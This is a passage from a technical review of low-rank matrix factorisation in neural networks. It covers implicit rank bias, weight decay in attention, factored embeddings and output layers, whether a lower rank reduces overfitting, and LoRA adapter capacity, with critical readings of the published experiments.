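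Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, turned the suspicion into a proof. They showed that on some natural matrix factorisation problems, gradient descent drives every norm towards infinity, so it cannot be minimising any of them. A 2 × 2 matrix is enough to see how this can happen. Suppose that the known entries are

W = [ ?  1 ; 1  0 ],

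with the top-left entry missing. If the missing entry is w, the nuclear norm is √(w² + 4), so the smallest nuclear norm is at w = 0, where both singular values equal 1. But suppose that the factors start small and balanced, and that their product has a positive determinant. Each singular value of the product grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, so it can approach zero but never cross it, and the determinant stays positive. Hence w times the bottom-right entry must exceed the product of the other two entries. As the fit improves, the bottom-right entry approaches 0 and the product of the other two approaches 1, so w has to grow without limit. At w = 10 the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. The matrix comes ever closer to rank one while its norms grow, which supports Razin and Cohen's suggestion that the bias is better described as minimising rank. The argument does not cover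 starts with a negative determinant.

In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) reached a similar view by analysing the training dynamics. They showed that, under some assumptions, gradient descent on two factors from an infinitesimal initialisation is equivalent to greedy low-rank learning, which searches for a good fit at low rank and raises the rank as needed. They used this equivalence to construct counterexamples to the 2017 conjecture.

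The main condition of these results is a start close to zero, which ordinary language-model training does not meet. Kobayashi and colleagues used a standard initialisation, in which the query and key matrices have random entries with a standard deviation of 0.02. With a hidden size of 756 and a head size of 64, each head's score matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ starts with 64 singular values of around 0.3. All 64 directions are present from the first step, so the strong ones lack the long lead that the theorems rely on. AdamW weakens the effect further because it rescales gradients, which lets a direction with a weak signal grow almost as fast as one with a strong signal.

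### Weight decay and dense matrices

Stochastic gradient descent with weight decay can lower the rank of a dense matrix as well. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, start from the fact that a single gradient has low rank. When a fully connected layer processes one example, the gradient with respect to its matrix is a column times a row, which has rank one. For a batch of b examples, the rank is at most b. If each step shrinks the matrix by a factor 1 − δ, then after n steps

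W_now = (1 − δ)ⁿ W_old + (the last n updates, each scaled down by later decay).

The updates together have rank at most bn, and the old matrix fades exponentially. The current matrix is therefore close to one of rank bn. With a relative tolerance of τ, the theorem gives a rank of at most

k b ln(2/τ) / δ,

where k is the number of times that the layer applies its matrix to each example. The bound does not depend on the width of the layer, the data or the starting weights. It assumes only that the norm of the matrix settles down, which Galanti and colleagues confirmed in their runs.

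Galanti and colleagues call the bound loose. They made it informative by using a batch of six images and a layer 10,000 wide, where it limits the rank to about 7,100 at a tolerance of 30%. For language models it is vacuous, because a projection acts on every token, so k is the length of the text. Kobayashi and colleagues used batches of 128 sequences of 756 tokens, or 96,768 tokens in all, so the gradient from a single batch can already have the full rank of 756. *Neural Rank Collapse* similarly objects that the result becomes trivial when the batch size is comparable to the number of parameters. With AdamW, even the update from a rank-one gradient need not have low rank, because dividing a rank-one matrix entry by entry generally raises its rank.

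The bound's qualitative predictions held in experiments with image classifiers. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay all produced lower ranks, and batch size made little difference without decay. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same work, describes the benefit to test performance as noticeable but marginal. Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori take a different theoretical route in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks* and also find a low-rank bias at the stationary points of training with a squared penalty. At these points the layers also have equal norms, which is the deeper-network counterpart of balanced factors.

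In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), higher weight decay lowered the rank of the weight matrices. Models with moderate decay could outperform models without any, but too much decay made the matrices' norms collapse.

### Attention heads as decayed products

An attention head's query and key matrices affect its scores only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so they meet the main structural condition of the nuclear-norm result without deliberate factoring. The value and output matrices also act only through their product, because the attention weights mix tokens but not the coordinates within each token's vector. Developers routinely apply weight decay to all four matrices, and Kobayashi and colleagues list GPT-3, LLaMA and Llama 2 as models with a decay of 0.1. The theory therefore predicts pressure towards a rank even lower than the head size.

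To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text with AdamW, and varied the decay of the attention matrices separately from that of the feed-forward layers. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of the total. Stronger attention decay lowered this share for both products, and the usual value of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. The effect on test perplexity was much smaller:

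| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.98 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Each figure has a standard error of up to 0.04. In every row, an attention decay of 0.1 gave the lowest perplexity and 0.25 was slightly worse, so some pressure on rank may help and more may hurt. Attention decay improved perplexity by at most about 1%. Feed-forward decay improved it by about 3%, but the identity for products does not apply there because a nonlinear function separates the two matrices. Most of the benefit of weight decay in these models must therefore come from something other than pressure on rank.

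Kobayashi and colleagues also checked for the effect in the released weights of Llama 2. In each head, corresponding rows of the query and key matrices had nearly equal norms, and half the sum of the squared norms nearly equalled the nuclear norm of the product. They take this as a sign that decay was already acting as a nuclear-norm penalty. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because two large random matrices with the same spread of entries are nearly balanced at initialisation, and gradient descent preserves that balance even without decay. Balance also doesn't show that the product has low rank, since balanced factors can have full rank.

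Han and colleagues repeated the test on larger models and found a much weaker effect at ordinary settings. In one-billion-parameter models with the OLMo-2 architecture, the default decay of 0.1 left both products close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but barely changed that of the value–output product. In Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–output product stayed about the same up to a decay of 1.0, above which both rank and performance collapsed. The theory predicts the direction of the change but doesn't explain why the two products respond so differently. The derivation also doesn't carry over directly to OLMo-2, which normalises each query and key before comparing them, so shrinking the query and key matrices doesn't shrink the scores.

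In Han and colleagues' experiments on OLMo-2 models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the gap between validation and training loss shrank steadily as weight decay increased. They conjecture that a lower-rank query–key product keeps the model from fitting noise. But the decay setting applied to the whole model, and decay also changes how far each training step moves the weights, so we can't tell how much the lower rank contributed to the reduction in overfitting.

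Strong decay no longer improved validation loss when the model was trained on more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best decay for this model was 0.6. At 140 tokens per parameter, validation loss was 2.609 with a decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. This is consistent with the counting bound, under which the largest possible gap shrinks as the number of examples per parameter grows, so a regulariser can gain less by narrowing it.

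## Experiments on factored input and output layers

Speech researchers factored output layers four years before Yang and colleagues analysed the softmax bottleneck. In the speech recognisers of the early 2010s, a feed-forward network took each short slice of audio and scored thousands of targets, each a fragment of a speech sound between particular neighbouring sounds. The last matrix of such networks held most of the parameters, so Tara Sainath and colleagues replaced it with two thin ones in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorization for Deep Neural Network Training with High-Dimensional Output Targets* (2013).

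One speech recognition network, trained on 400 hours of broadcast news, had hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 6,000 targets. Its last matrix held 6.1 million of its 10.7 million parameters, or 57%. Replacing that matrix with two factors of inner width 128 reduced the 6.1 million to 0.9 million and shrank the whole network by about half. On three speech tasks with 50 to 400 hours of audio, factoring removed 30% to 50% of the parameters and cut training time by roughly the same share. The factored networks' word error rates stayed within a few tenths of a percentage point of the dense networks' rates. A low rank probably suits these targets because many of them are variants of the same sound and should get similar scores.

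### ALBERT's embedding sizes

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, brought the idea to transformers by factoring the vocabulary matrix of BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words. They argued that token embeddings need fewer dimensions than hidden vectors because embeddings don't have to represent a token's context. They also noted that a large vocabulary matrix wastes parameters, because each training step updates only a few of its rows. ALBERT also saves parameters by using the same weights in all its layers.

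To choose an embedding size, the ALBERT paper compared several, keeping the hidden size at 768 and the vocabulary at 30,000 tokens. It tested each size both with weights shared across all 12 layers and with separate weights for each layer. Each model was trained on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned on five tasks: two versions of the SQuAD reading test, exam questions (RACE), inference between sentences (MNLI) and sentiment (SST-2). The scores below are averages over the five tasks.

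| Embedding size | Vocabulary parameters | Total, separate layers | Score, separate layers | Total, shared layers | Score, shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0M | 87M | 81.3 | 10M | 79.0 |
| 128 | 3.9M | 89M | 81.7 | 12M | 80.1 |
| 256 | 7.9M | 93M | 81.8 | 16M | 79.6 |
| 768 (dense) | 23.0M | 108M | 82.3 | 31M | 79.8 |

When layers have separate parameters, the score rises slowly with each increase in embedding size. Reducing the size from 768 to 128 lowers the score by 0.6 points and removes 18% of the model's parameters. When layers share parameters, a size of 128 scores best, and Lan and colleagues used it in all their later models.

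With an embedding size of 128, the factored model beat the dense one by only 0.3 points, and not on every task. It did better on both SQuAD tests and on RACE, but worse on MNLI and SST-2. Elsewhere in the paper, Lan and colleagues report an MNLI score of 82.0 instead of 81.6 for the same factored model with shared layers, which closes the gap on that task. It is safest to conclude only that factoring didn't lower scores when the layers shared weights.

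Nouriborji, Rohanian and colleagues (2022), in *MiniALBERT*, also found that the score barely changed as the embedding rank fell. They trained small models with shared layers to imitate BERT, added a small separate module to each layer, and tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The average GLUE score was 79.70 with a dense embedding, 79.78 at rank 312 and 79.92 at rank 128, and the models had 32, 18 and 12 million parameters respectively. They used a single random seed, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are weak evidence that one rank is better than another.

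Lan and colleagues also found that sharing all layers lowered the average by 2.5 points with the dense embedding and by 1.5 at size 128. In the dense shared model, the vocabulary matrix holds about three quarters of all parameters, and the single shared block has only about seven million. A larger vocabulary matrix can do little for a model limited by its block.

### Cutting only the input embedding

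ALBERT's parameter totals are too small to include more than one vocabulary matrix, so the same matrix must serve as both the input embedding and the output layer. Its embedding size therefore limits the rank of both. Wies and colleagues limited only the input rank. They trained 12-layer models of width 680 to predict the next token, factored the input embedding at ranks from 16 to 680, and kept a separate, dense output matrix so that the softmax bottleneck could not affect the result.

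For comparison, they trained models with dense embeddings and narrower layers, ranging from 50 to 75 million parameters. Test loss rose much faster per parameter removed when they lowered the embedding rank than when they narrowed the whole network. At rank 16, a network of about 70 million parameters did no better than one with dense embeddings that was 25% smaller. Noise is unlikely to explain this, since they trained seven of the architectures five times each and the test losses agreed to about 0.001.

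A low embedding rank also changed the best balance between depth and width. Wies and colleagues compared networks of 24 and 48 layers with equal parameter counts, using a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and an embedding rank capped at 500. The 48-layer network began to perform better once the 24-layer network reached a width of 504, just above the embedding rank. This fits their theorem that width beyond the embedding rank adds little.

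Several differences could explain why ALBERT lost so little and these models so much.

Rank 16 at width 680 keeps one direction in 42, a deeper cut than any in ALBERT, which used one in six after a sweep that stopped at one in 12. Wies and colleagues applied their 25% figure to the largest ALBERT, whose embedding rank of 128 keeps one direction in 32, but that is still eight times as many directions as rank 16 keeps. The extrapolation holds only if the ratio matters more than the number of directions, which they did not test.

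Results from ALBERT's larger models are evidence against the strongest reading of the theorem. With the embedding size fixed at 128, doubling the hidden size of a 24-layer model from 1,024 to 2,048 raised the average score from 82.4 to 85.5, and a 12-layer model with a hidden size of 4,096 reached 88.7. Increasing the width far beyond the embedding rank still improved scores, presumably because of the feed-forward layers, which the proof leaves out. A dense embedding might have improved them more, but Lan and colleagues did not train one at those sizes.

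The experiments also use different measures. Test loss in next-token prediction depends on the probability of every token, whereas ALBERT's scores come from tasks for which fine-tuning replaces the output layer. A model could therefore predict words somewhat less accurately and still do equally well on those tasks.

Wies and colleagues also plotted loss against total size, which makes the rise in loss look steep when a small matrix is cut. Twelve standard blocks of width 680 hold about 67 million parameters, so the embedding can have contributed only a few million to the reported totals. Lowering its rank raised the loss but barely reduced the total. Their result is good evidence that a very low input rank does harm. It is weaker evidence about models with a large vocabulary matrix, where the freed parameters could go into wider or deeper layers.

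### Cutting only the output layer

Godey and Artzi varied the output rank, but their experiment could not show whether the harm came from the limited scores or from the narrower path for the gradient. Murugan (2026) separated the two in small models in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*

Murugan's control computes the scores with a dense output matrix and updates that matrix in the ordinary way. Only the gradient sent to the layers below changes. Murugan passes it through the best rank-r approximation of the matrix and rescales it to its usual size. A second version of the model has a factored output layer of the same rank, so the rank limit applies to both the scores and the gradient. The table gives the increase in validation loss over ordinary training, averaged over five runs.

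| Model | Rank | Only the gradient limited | Output layer factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 32, 256 byte values as tokens | 16 | +0.063 | +0.144 |
| Width 32, 256 byte values as tokens | 8 | +0.080 | +0.183 |
| Width 32, 256 byte values as tokens | 4 | +0.202 | +0.293 |
| Width 96, 8,192 tokens | 48 | +0.059 | +0.180 |

At half rank, the narrower gradient accounts for between a third and just under half of the damage. The rest must come from the scores that the factored layer can no longer produce, or from how its two factors train. At rank 4, the gradient accounts for more than two thirds of the damage.

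The larger of these models has only 2.26 million parameters and was trained on 1.23 million tokens. Its loss of 5.97, a perplexity of about 390, shows that it had barely begun to learn. The split between the two causes could look different in a two-billion-parameter model trained on 11 billion tokens. The control also removes directions that a dense layer would return to the model, so it cannot show whether the much larger part of the gradient that no dense layer returns would be useful.

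Murugan found that this larger part helps to update the output matrix, though it never reaches the layers below. Removing it from that update raised the loss of the width-32 model by 0.63, more than any of the cuts in the table.

Another of Murugan's experiments tests whether too few separate sequences could explain why Godey and Artzi's models failed on SpamLang, their language of repeated symbols. Murugan trained a simple model to map each symbol to a fixed partner, always with 128 training positions per symbol. The model got every answer right when those positions came from 128 separate sequences, but only 26.6% right when they came from two sequences of 64 repeats. This shows that too few separate sequences can cause such a failure without any change in the output layer's rank. Murugan's model is not a transformer, however, so the test doesn't prove that this is why Godey and Artzi's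 models failed.

### A factored matrix of concepts

Long, narrow matrices also appear in models for reasons unrelated to the vocabulary. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B, a model that passes its predictions through a list of concepts so that people can see which ones led to a given word. Just before the output layer, it rewrites the hidden vector as

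h = k + u + ε,

where k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 concepts with human-readable labels, u is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 concepts that the model discovers by itself, and ε is whatever remains.

The matrix of discovered concepts is the largest part that this design adds. It would have 414 million parameters at the model's hidden size of 4,096, but factoring it at rank 256 reduces the count about 15-fold, to 27 million.

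Madsen and colleagues compared the dense and factored matrices in a smaller model. Validation loss, a question-answering score and a sentence-completion score overlapped throughout training. The contribution of the concepts, meaning how much of the prediction goes through k and u instead of ε, stayed at about 0.90 with the dense matrix and about 0.80 with the factored one. They judged the saving worth this reduction.

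The output layer still receives the full hidden vector, which helps explain the unchanged capability. Because ε is defined as the difference between h and the two sums, it contains everything that the factored matrix can't express. Only random removal of ε during training discourages the model from relying on it. When Madsen and colleagues removed ε altogether in a separate test, sentence-completion accuracy fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. A factored vocabulary matrix has no equivalent of ε, so the finding of unchanged capability can't be extended to the input embedding or the output layer.

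Rank 256 was also a milder restriction for the smaller model, which had a hidden size of 2,304. It kept one direction in nine and made the matrix about nine times smaller. In the 8B model, the same rank keeps one direction in 16, so the contribution could fall by more than 0.10.

### Multilingual vocabularies, draft models and truncated embeddings

Vocabulary matrices have grown since ALBERT, mostly because models cover more languages. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives 537 million parameters for the input embedding of a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, and 6.14 billion for a hypothetical multilingual model with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and a hidden size of 24,576.

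Factoring the embedding lets a trained model add a language with few new parameters. *HYPEROFA* (2025) uses the truncated SVD to split the old embedding into a tall factor with one short row per token and a small factor that all languages share, so a new token needs only its own short row. The method assumes that the directions learned from the old vocabulary are enough for the new language, because new tokens cannot use any others, however long the rest of the model trains.

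*BaldWhisper* (2025) specialises Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, for a single language. In a small version of Whisper, one matrix with 384 columns serves as both input embedding and output layer. *BaldWhisper* factors this matrix with an inner width of 96, which leaves about a quarter of the parameters. The paper argues that so large a reduction is possible because a model for one language no longer needs many of the features that distinguish the others. After truncation, the factored model is trained on a combination of the ordinary loss and a penalty for departing from the original model's internal vectors.

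In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. A low-rank output layer is easier to justify in the draft model, because a poor proposal slows generation but doesn't change the quality of the final text. *SlimSpec* (2026) factors this layer, which cuts its arithmetic by a factor of nearly d/r and still scores the whole vocabulary. A lower rank makes each proposal faster but leads the large model to reject more of them. The best rank can be well below what a model that writes the final text would need.

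Xue and colleagues object that factoring along the hidden size strictly limits the rank of the token vectors, and their MultiHashFormer uses short codes instead.

Giudice and Russo Russo (2026), in *A KAN-based Non-linear Factorization for Embedding Layer Compression*, tested the effect of truncating an embedding that was already small. They trained vectors of length 50 for about 37,000 words with skip-gram, a method that learns a word's vector from the words around it, and then cut the rank to 25 with the SVD. Accuracy fell from 20.3% to 10.0% on analogies about grammar and from 22.4% to 10.3% on analogies about meaning. The average loss over four tests was 28.8%. Up to three further passes through the training text reduced this loss to 17.1%.

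They then replaced the small second factor with learned curves, one for each pair of inner and output coordinates, which added about 1% to the parameter count. After further training, the best version lost 11.7%. Its word vectors no longer have to lie in a 25-dimensional subspace, so, as in CoLA, a nonlinear function recovers part of what a plain rank limit loses. A dense model with vectors of length 25, trained from the start, would have shown how much of the original loss came from truncation and how much from having half the parameters.

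*FLiP* (2026) describes a linear model that recovers words from sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a sentence of text or speech. Splitting the model's vocabulary matrix into two factors gave better results than training the matrix directly, even when the inner width equalled the length of the vectors and both forms could therefore represent the same matrices. The paper attributes the gain to the implicit regularisation of factored training. This is plausible because gradient descent tends to emphasise strong directions, but the factored version also has a penalty that pushes entries of the tall factor to zero, which may account for some of the gain.

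### Choosing a rank

The number of directions kept seems to matter more than the fraction kept. Halving the output rank of Godey and Artzi's models from 4,096 to 2,048 lowered benchmark performance by 0.55 points. Halving it from 96 to 48 in Murugan's larger model raised perplexity by about 20%, and reducing the length of Giudice and Russo Russo's word vectors from 50 to 25 halved analogy accuracy before retraining. The measures and the amounts of training differ, so this comparison is rough. Still, a rule such as "use a quarter of the hidden size" would keep more directions than necessary in large models and too few in small ones.

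Each successive halving of the rank removes fewer parameters but tends to lower scores more. In ALBERT with separate layers, reducing the rank from 768 to 128 removed 19 million parameters and lost 0.6 points, or about 0.03 points per million. Reducing it further to 64 removed two million more and lost another 0.4 points, about six times as much per parameter. In Godey and Artzi's benchmarks, scores start to fall faster at a higher rank. Reducing the output layer's rank from 4,096 to 256 removed 188 million parameters and lost 1.7 points, but halving it again removed only seven million and lost 2.8 points. A sweep of four or five training runs that doubles the rank each time will find where scores start to fall faster.

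When a model has separate input and output matrices, their ranks need to be chosen separately. The feed-forward layers above the input can partly compensate for a low input rank, but no layer follows the output layer to correct its scores. A model that uses one matrix for both needs a rank high enough for whichever requires more.

A fair test of a rank also needs a dense model of the same total size. Wies and colleagues included such models. ALBERT's sweep did not, so it shows how much accuracy a given cut loses but not whether a narrower dense model would have lost less. The comparison matters most in small models, where the vocabulary matrix holds most of the parameters. In very large models, factoring saves such a small share of the parameters that even a minor loss of accuracy is hard to justify.

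For the 270M Gemma model, rank 128 is at the bend of ALBERT's curve but below the bend in Godey and Artzi's, and the matrix also has to serve as the output layer. Rank 256 would be a safer first trial and would still remove about 100 million parameters. The choice may change when training text is scarce, the setting in which Gülbahar and colleagues tested a range of ranks.

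## Experiments on whether a lower rank reduces overfitting

A rank cap regularises a model only if the model does better on unseen data with the cap than without it. Doing equally well with fewer parameters is a separate benefit. A gain from the cap should be easiest to find when training text is scarce.

Gülbahar and colleagues trained models on 10 million words, or about 13 million tokens, and made ten passes over this text with each model. This is one of the two training set sizes in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that limits language models to amounts of text closer to what a child hears. Their dense model had 41.1 million parameters, which gives about 0.3 tokens per parameter, whereas Han and colleagues used 20 for most of their models. Gülbahar and colleagues also trained standard transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Training loss kept falling as the models grew,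 but with small training sets benchmark scores levelled off and then dropped, which they attribute to overfitting.

### Embedding size with 10 million words

An experiment to choose an embedding size used a 12-layer transformer with a hidden size of 384 and varied the inner width of its separate input and output matrices. The model was tested on three benchmarks. BLiMP tests whether the model can identify the grammatical sentence in a pair, and COMPS tests whether it can identify the more plausible of two statements about a concept. LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage, with credit given if the correct word is among its five most likely predictions. Each score is a percentage averaged over three runs.

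| Embedding size | Total parameters | BLiMP | COMPS | LAMBADA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20.2M | 70.51 | 51.96 | 9.79 | 44.09 |
| 128 | 24.5M | 69.79 | 52.33 | 12.49 | 44.87 |
| 192 | 28.7M | 70.09 | 52.62 | 12.48 | 45.07 |
| 256 | 32.9M | 69.02 | 52.55 | 12.43 | 44.67 |
| 320 | 37.2M | 69.25 | 52.31 | 13.01 | 44.86 |
| 384 (dense) | 41.1M | 68.97 | 52.88 | 12.93 | 44.93 |

The best average, at size 192, is only 0.14 points above the dense model's. The averages dip at 256 and then rise again, so random variation is probably at least as large as that gain. Gülbahar and colleagues call the differences between nearby settings small and 192 a balanced choice, but they don't claim it is optimal.

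The average combines two opposite trends. BLiMP is 1.5 points higher at size 64 than with the dense matrix, as regularisation would predict. LAMBADA falls by about three points over the same range, almost entirely between 128 and 64. COMPS stays close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its small differences mean little. The BLiMP trend is the best sign in this sweep that a lower rank helps on unseen text, but every cut in rank also removed parameters. The sweep also includes no training or validation losses, which would show whether the low-rank models fit their training text less closely.

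Halving the rank didn't stop the model from overfitting. When Gülbahar and colleagues trained the size-192 model for 146 passes through the text instead of ten, its average fell from 45.07 to 41.47 and its BLiMP score fell by seven points. They did not train the dense version for as long, so it is unclear whether it would have lost more.

### The recursive model

Factoring made a larger difference in their recursive model, which applies one shared transformer block 16 times, much as ALBERT does. They compared this model, with a hidden size of 640 and an embedding size of 192, with two unfactored versions, one with the same hidden size and one narrower. The split between vocabulary and other parameters can be calculated from the matrix sizes.

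| Recursive model | Vocabulary parameters | Other parameters | Total | BLiMP | LAMBADA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size 640, factored | 12.8M | 14.8M | 27.6M | 70.85 | 14.46 | 46.16 |
| Hidden size 640, unfactored | 41.9M | 14.8M | 56.7M | 68.13 | 13.81 | 44.90 |
| Hidden size 384, unfactored | 25.2M | 5.3M | 30.5M | 68.70 | 11.17 | 44.09 |

At the same hidden size, the factored model has half the parameters and scores 1.26 points higher on unseen data on average. The lower rank again does better on BLiMP, by 2.7 points.

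The size of the gain is uncertain because each row is a single run with the same random seed. The factored model scored 46.16 in that run but averages 45.80 over three seeds. If the unfactored run was typical, the true gap is nearer 0.9 points. Gülbahar and colleagues also compare 46.16 with the three-seed average of their best standard transformer, 45.07, which gives a lead of 1.09 points. Using three-seed averages for both models reduces that lead to 0.73 points.

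The narrower model was meant to test whether parameter count explains the gain. Cutting the hidden size to 384 brought its parameter count close to that of the factored model, but also shrank the shared block to about a third of its size. Its vocabulary matrices have twice the rank of the factored ones. Because the two models differ in both block size and rank, the narrower model's low score is weak evidence about rank, though it is good evidence that a small model should put its parameters in the block.

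Weight decay is another possible explanation. Gülbahar and colleagues tuned their settings locally and did not repeat the search for every model. They note that earlier work had controlled overfitting in large models with much stronger decay than usual. A dense model with a better-chosen decay might have performed as well as the factored one.

With 100 million words, their best recursive model did not factor its embeddings. It had 404 million parameters and averaged 63.93, while a factored model with 124 million parameters averaged 61.92. The models also differ in width, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rank, but it fits the expectation that capping the rank helps less as data grow.

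### Speech models with a soft penalty

An earlier speech study gave the dense model an equally careful search for its best regulariser. Kliegl, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Trace Norm Regularization and Faster Inference for Embedded Speech Recognition RNNs*, used the trace norm, another name for the nuclear norm. They trained recurrent speech recognisers on the Wall Street Journal corpus, which has only about 80 hours of speech, in two stages:

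1. They replaced each large matrix with two factors of full inner width, which cap nothing, and penalised the squared entries of both factors. As the identity in the section on regularisation implies, this penalises the nuclear norm of the product.
2. They multiplied the factors together, truncated the result with the SVD, and continued training the smaller model without any penalty.

For comparison, they trained ordinary dense matrices with a penalty on their squared entries and tuned its strength just as exhaustively. They measured the character error rate, the share of characters the model gets wrong, on held-out speech.

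The nuclear-norm penalty lowered the rank as intended. At a given error rate, matrices trained with it needed far fewer singular values to account for 90% of their squared norm than matrices trained with the ordinary penalty. But this did not make the best models more accurate. The three best first-stage models trained with each penalty all had error rates below 6.8%, and at each size the truncated models built from them had similar error rates. Truncated models built from an unregularised network did clearly worse.

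Regularisation mattered a great deal on this small corpus, and a penalty that favours low rank, the nuclear norm, did about as well as one that doesn't. The nuclear norm did help with compression. In training runs of 80 passes through the data, with a target of three million parameters, Kliegl and colleagues could switch to the small model after only 15 passes. The switch barely affected the error rate of the model trained with the nuclear norm, while the error rate of the model trained with the other penalty jumped before recovering. The final error was slightly lower with the nuclear norm.

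Kliegl and colleagues also compressed a production recogniser trained on more than 10,000 hours of speech, using similar factoring but no nuclear-norm penalty. The word error rate rose from 8.78% at 115.5 million parameters to 9.25% at 14.9 million and 9.80% at 10.9 million. With that much data, lowering the rank did not visibly improve accuracy, although reductions this large could hide a small gain.

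Winata, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2019), in *Lightweight and Efficient End-to-End Speech Recognition Using Low-Rank Transformer*, found lower error with a hard cap on rank. They factored the attention and feed-forward projections of a transformer and trained it on two speech collections of about 150 hours each, AiShell-1 (read Mandarin) and HKUST (telephone conversations). Unlike most studies, theirs compares the factored model with both a larger dense model and dense models of matching size.

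| Model | Parameters (AiShell-1) | Character error, AiShell-1 | Character error, HKUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, large | 25.1M | 13.49% | 29.21% |
| Dense, medium | 12.7M | 14.47% | 29.73% |
| Factored, rank 100 | 12.7M | 13.09% | 28.95% |
| Dense, small | 8.7M | 15.66% | 31.30% |
| Factored, rank 50 | 8.7M | 13.60% | 30.74% |

The factored models beat dense models of the same size on both collections, and at rank 100 they also beat the dense model with twice as many parameters. Winata and colleagues conclude that the factored models regularise better, because their validation loss was also lower. But if the large dense model had suffered from too many parameters, the medium one should have done better, and it did worse. Winata and colleagues also report that the factored models converged faster and reached a better minimum, so easier optimisation could explain part of the gain. The residual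 connections they describe adding to the factored layers might also have made optimisation easier.

Fernandez-Lopez, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Rank No More*, reported a smaller gain in a speech model with 243 million parameters. Limiting only the attention projections to 12% of full rank lowered the word error rate from 1.99% to 1.92% on one test set and from 2.66% to 2.61% on another. The first test set has 0.9 hours of speech, perhaps 10,000 words, so the gain on it is about seven words. A milder limit of 25% raised the error on both sets, to 2.50% and 2.84%. Regularisation would not normally hurt at a mild setting and help at a stronger one, so these gains may be noise.

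### When a dataset outgrows an adapter

LoRA experiments include many more rank sweeps, because LoRA's trained matrices, called an adapter, take little compute to train. These experiments limit only the rank of the weight update. An adapter whose rank is too low can't learn what the data contain, and one with a high rank might memorise the examples.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass through two instruction and reasoning datasets, and chose the best learning rate for each rank. High-rank adapters followed nearly the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first and then fell behind, which happened later at higher ranks. Their loss kept improving, but more slowly per training step.

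A rough count of bits predicts when a dataset will exceed an adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that a network stores about two bits per parameter, and notes that the loss on language-model data is around one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters, so it can store about six million bits, enough to memorise about six million tokens. This limit rises in proportion to the rank. The estimate is cautious, since a model can learn a task without memorising every token of its training set.

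Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw a similar pattern when training a model to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above did not. Each example had about 1,000 output tokens, so the dataset carried roughly 30 million bits. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the count above would give a rank-4 adapter room for 24 million bits and a rank-8 adapter room for 48 million, which matches the observed threshold. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), on storing documents in adapters, likewise found that the required rank roughly doubled each time the number of documents doubled. That result rests on a single seed and at most 99 documents.

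Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity directly by training adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, which can only be memorised. With 2,048 possible tokens, each sequence carries 704 bits, and the amount by which the model's total loss on a sequence falls below 704 bits is the information the adapter has memorised. In a small model with 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained parameter, a rank-16 adapter 3.40 and a rank-1 adapter 2.39. Total adapter storage therefore grew slightly faster than the rank, roughly as r^1.13.

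A lower rank limits how much an adapter can memorise, which could reduce overfitting. Experiments on random tokens can't show whether this limit still leaves the adapter enough capacity to generalise. The one-pass loss curves from Thinking Machines Lab can't show much about overfitting either, because each example's loss is recorded before the model has trained on it.

### Whether larger adapters overfit

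Several studies report worse generalisation at higher adapter ranks. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that the gap between training and test results generally widened with rank, though a wider gap alone does not imply a worse test result. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which raising the rank from 16 to 32 with 15,000 examples lowered the average test accuracy of the language model Phi3 on eight commonsense tasks from 81.8% to 80.3%.

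A poorly chosen learning rate can produce the same pattern. *Data Quality over Capacity* reports that larger ranks needed a lower learning rate, and that keeping the old one made performance drop as if the adapter had lost capacity. In a sweep that uses one learning rate for all ranks, unstable training may therefore look like overfitting.

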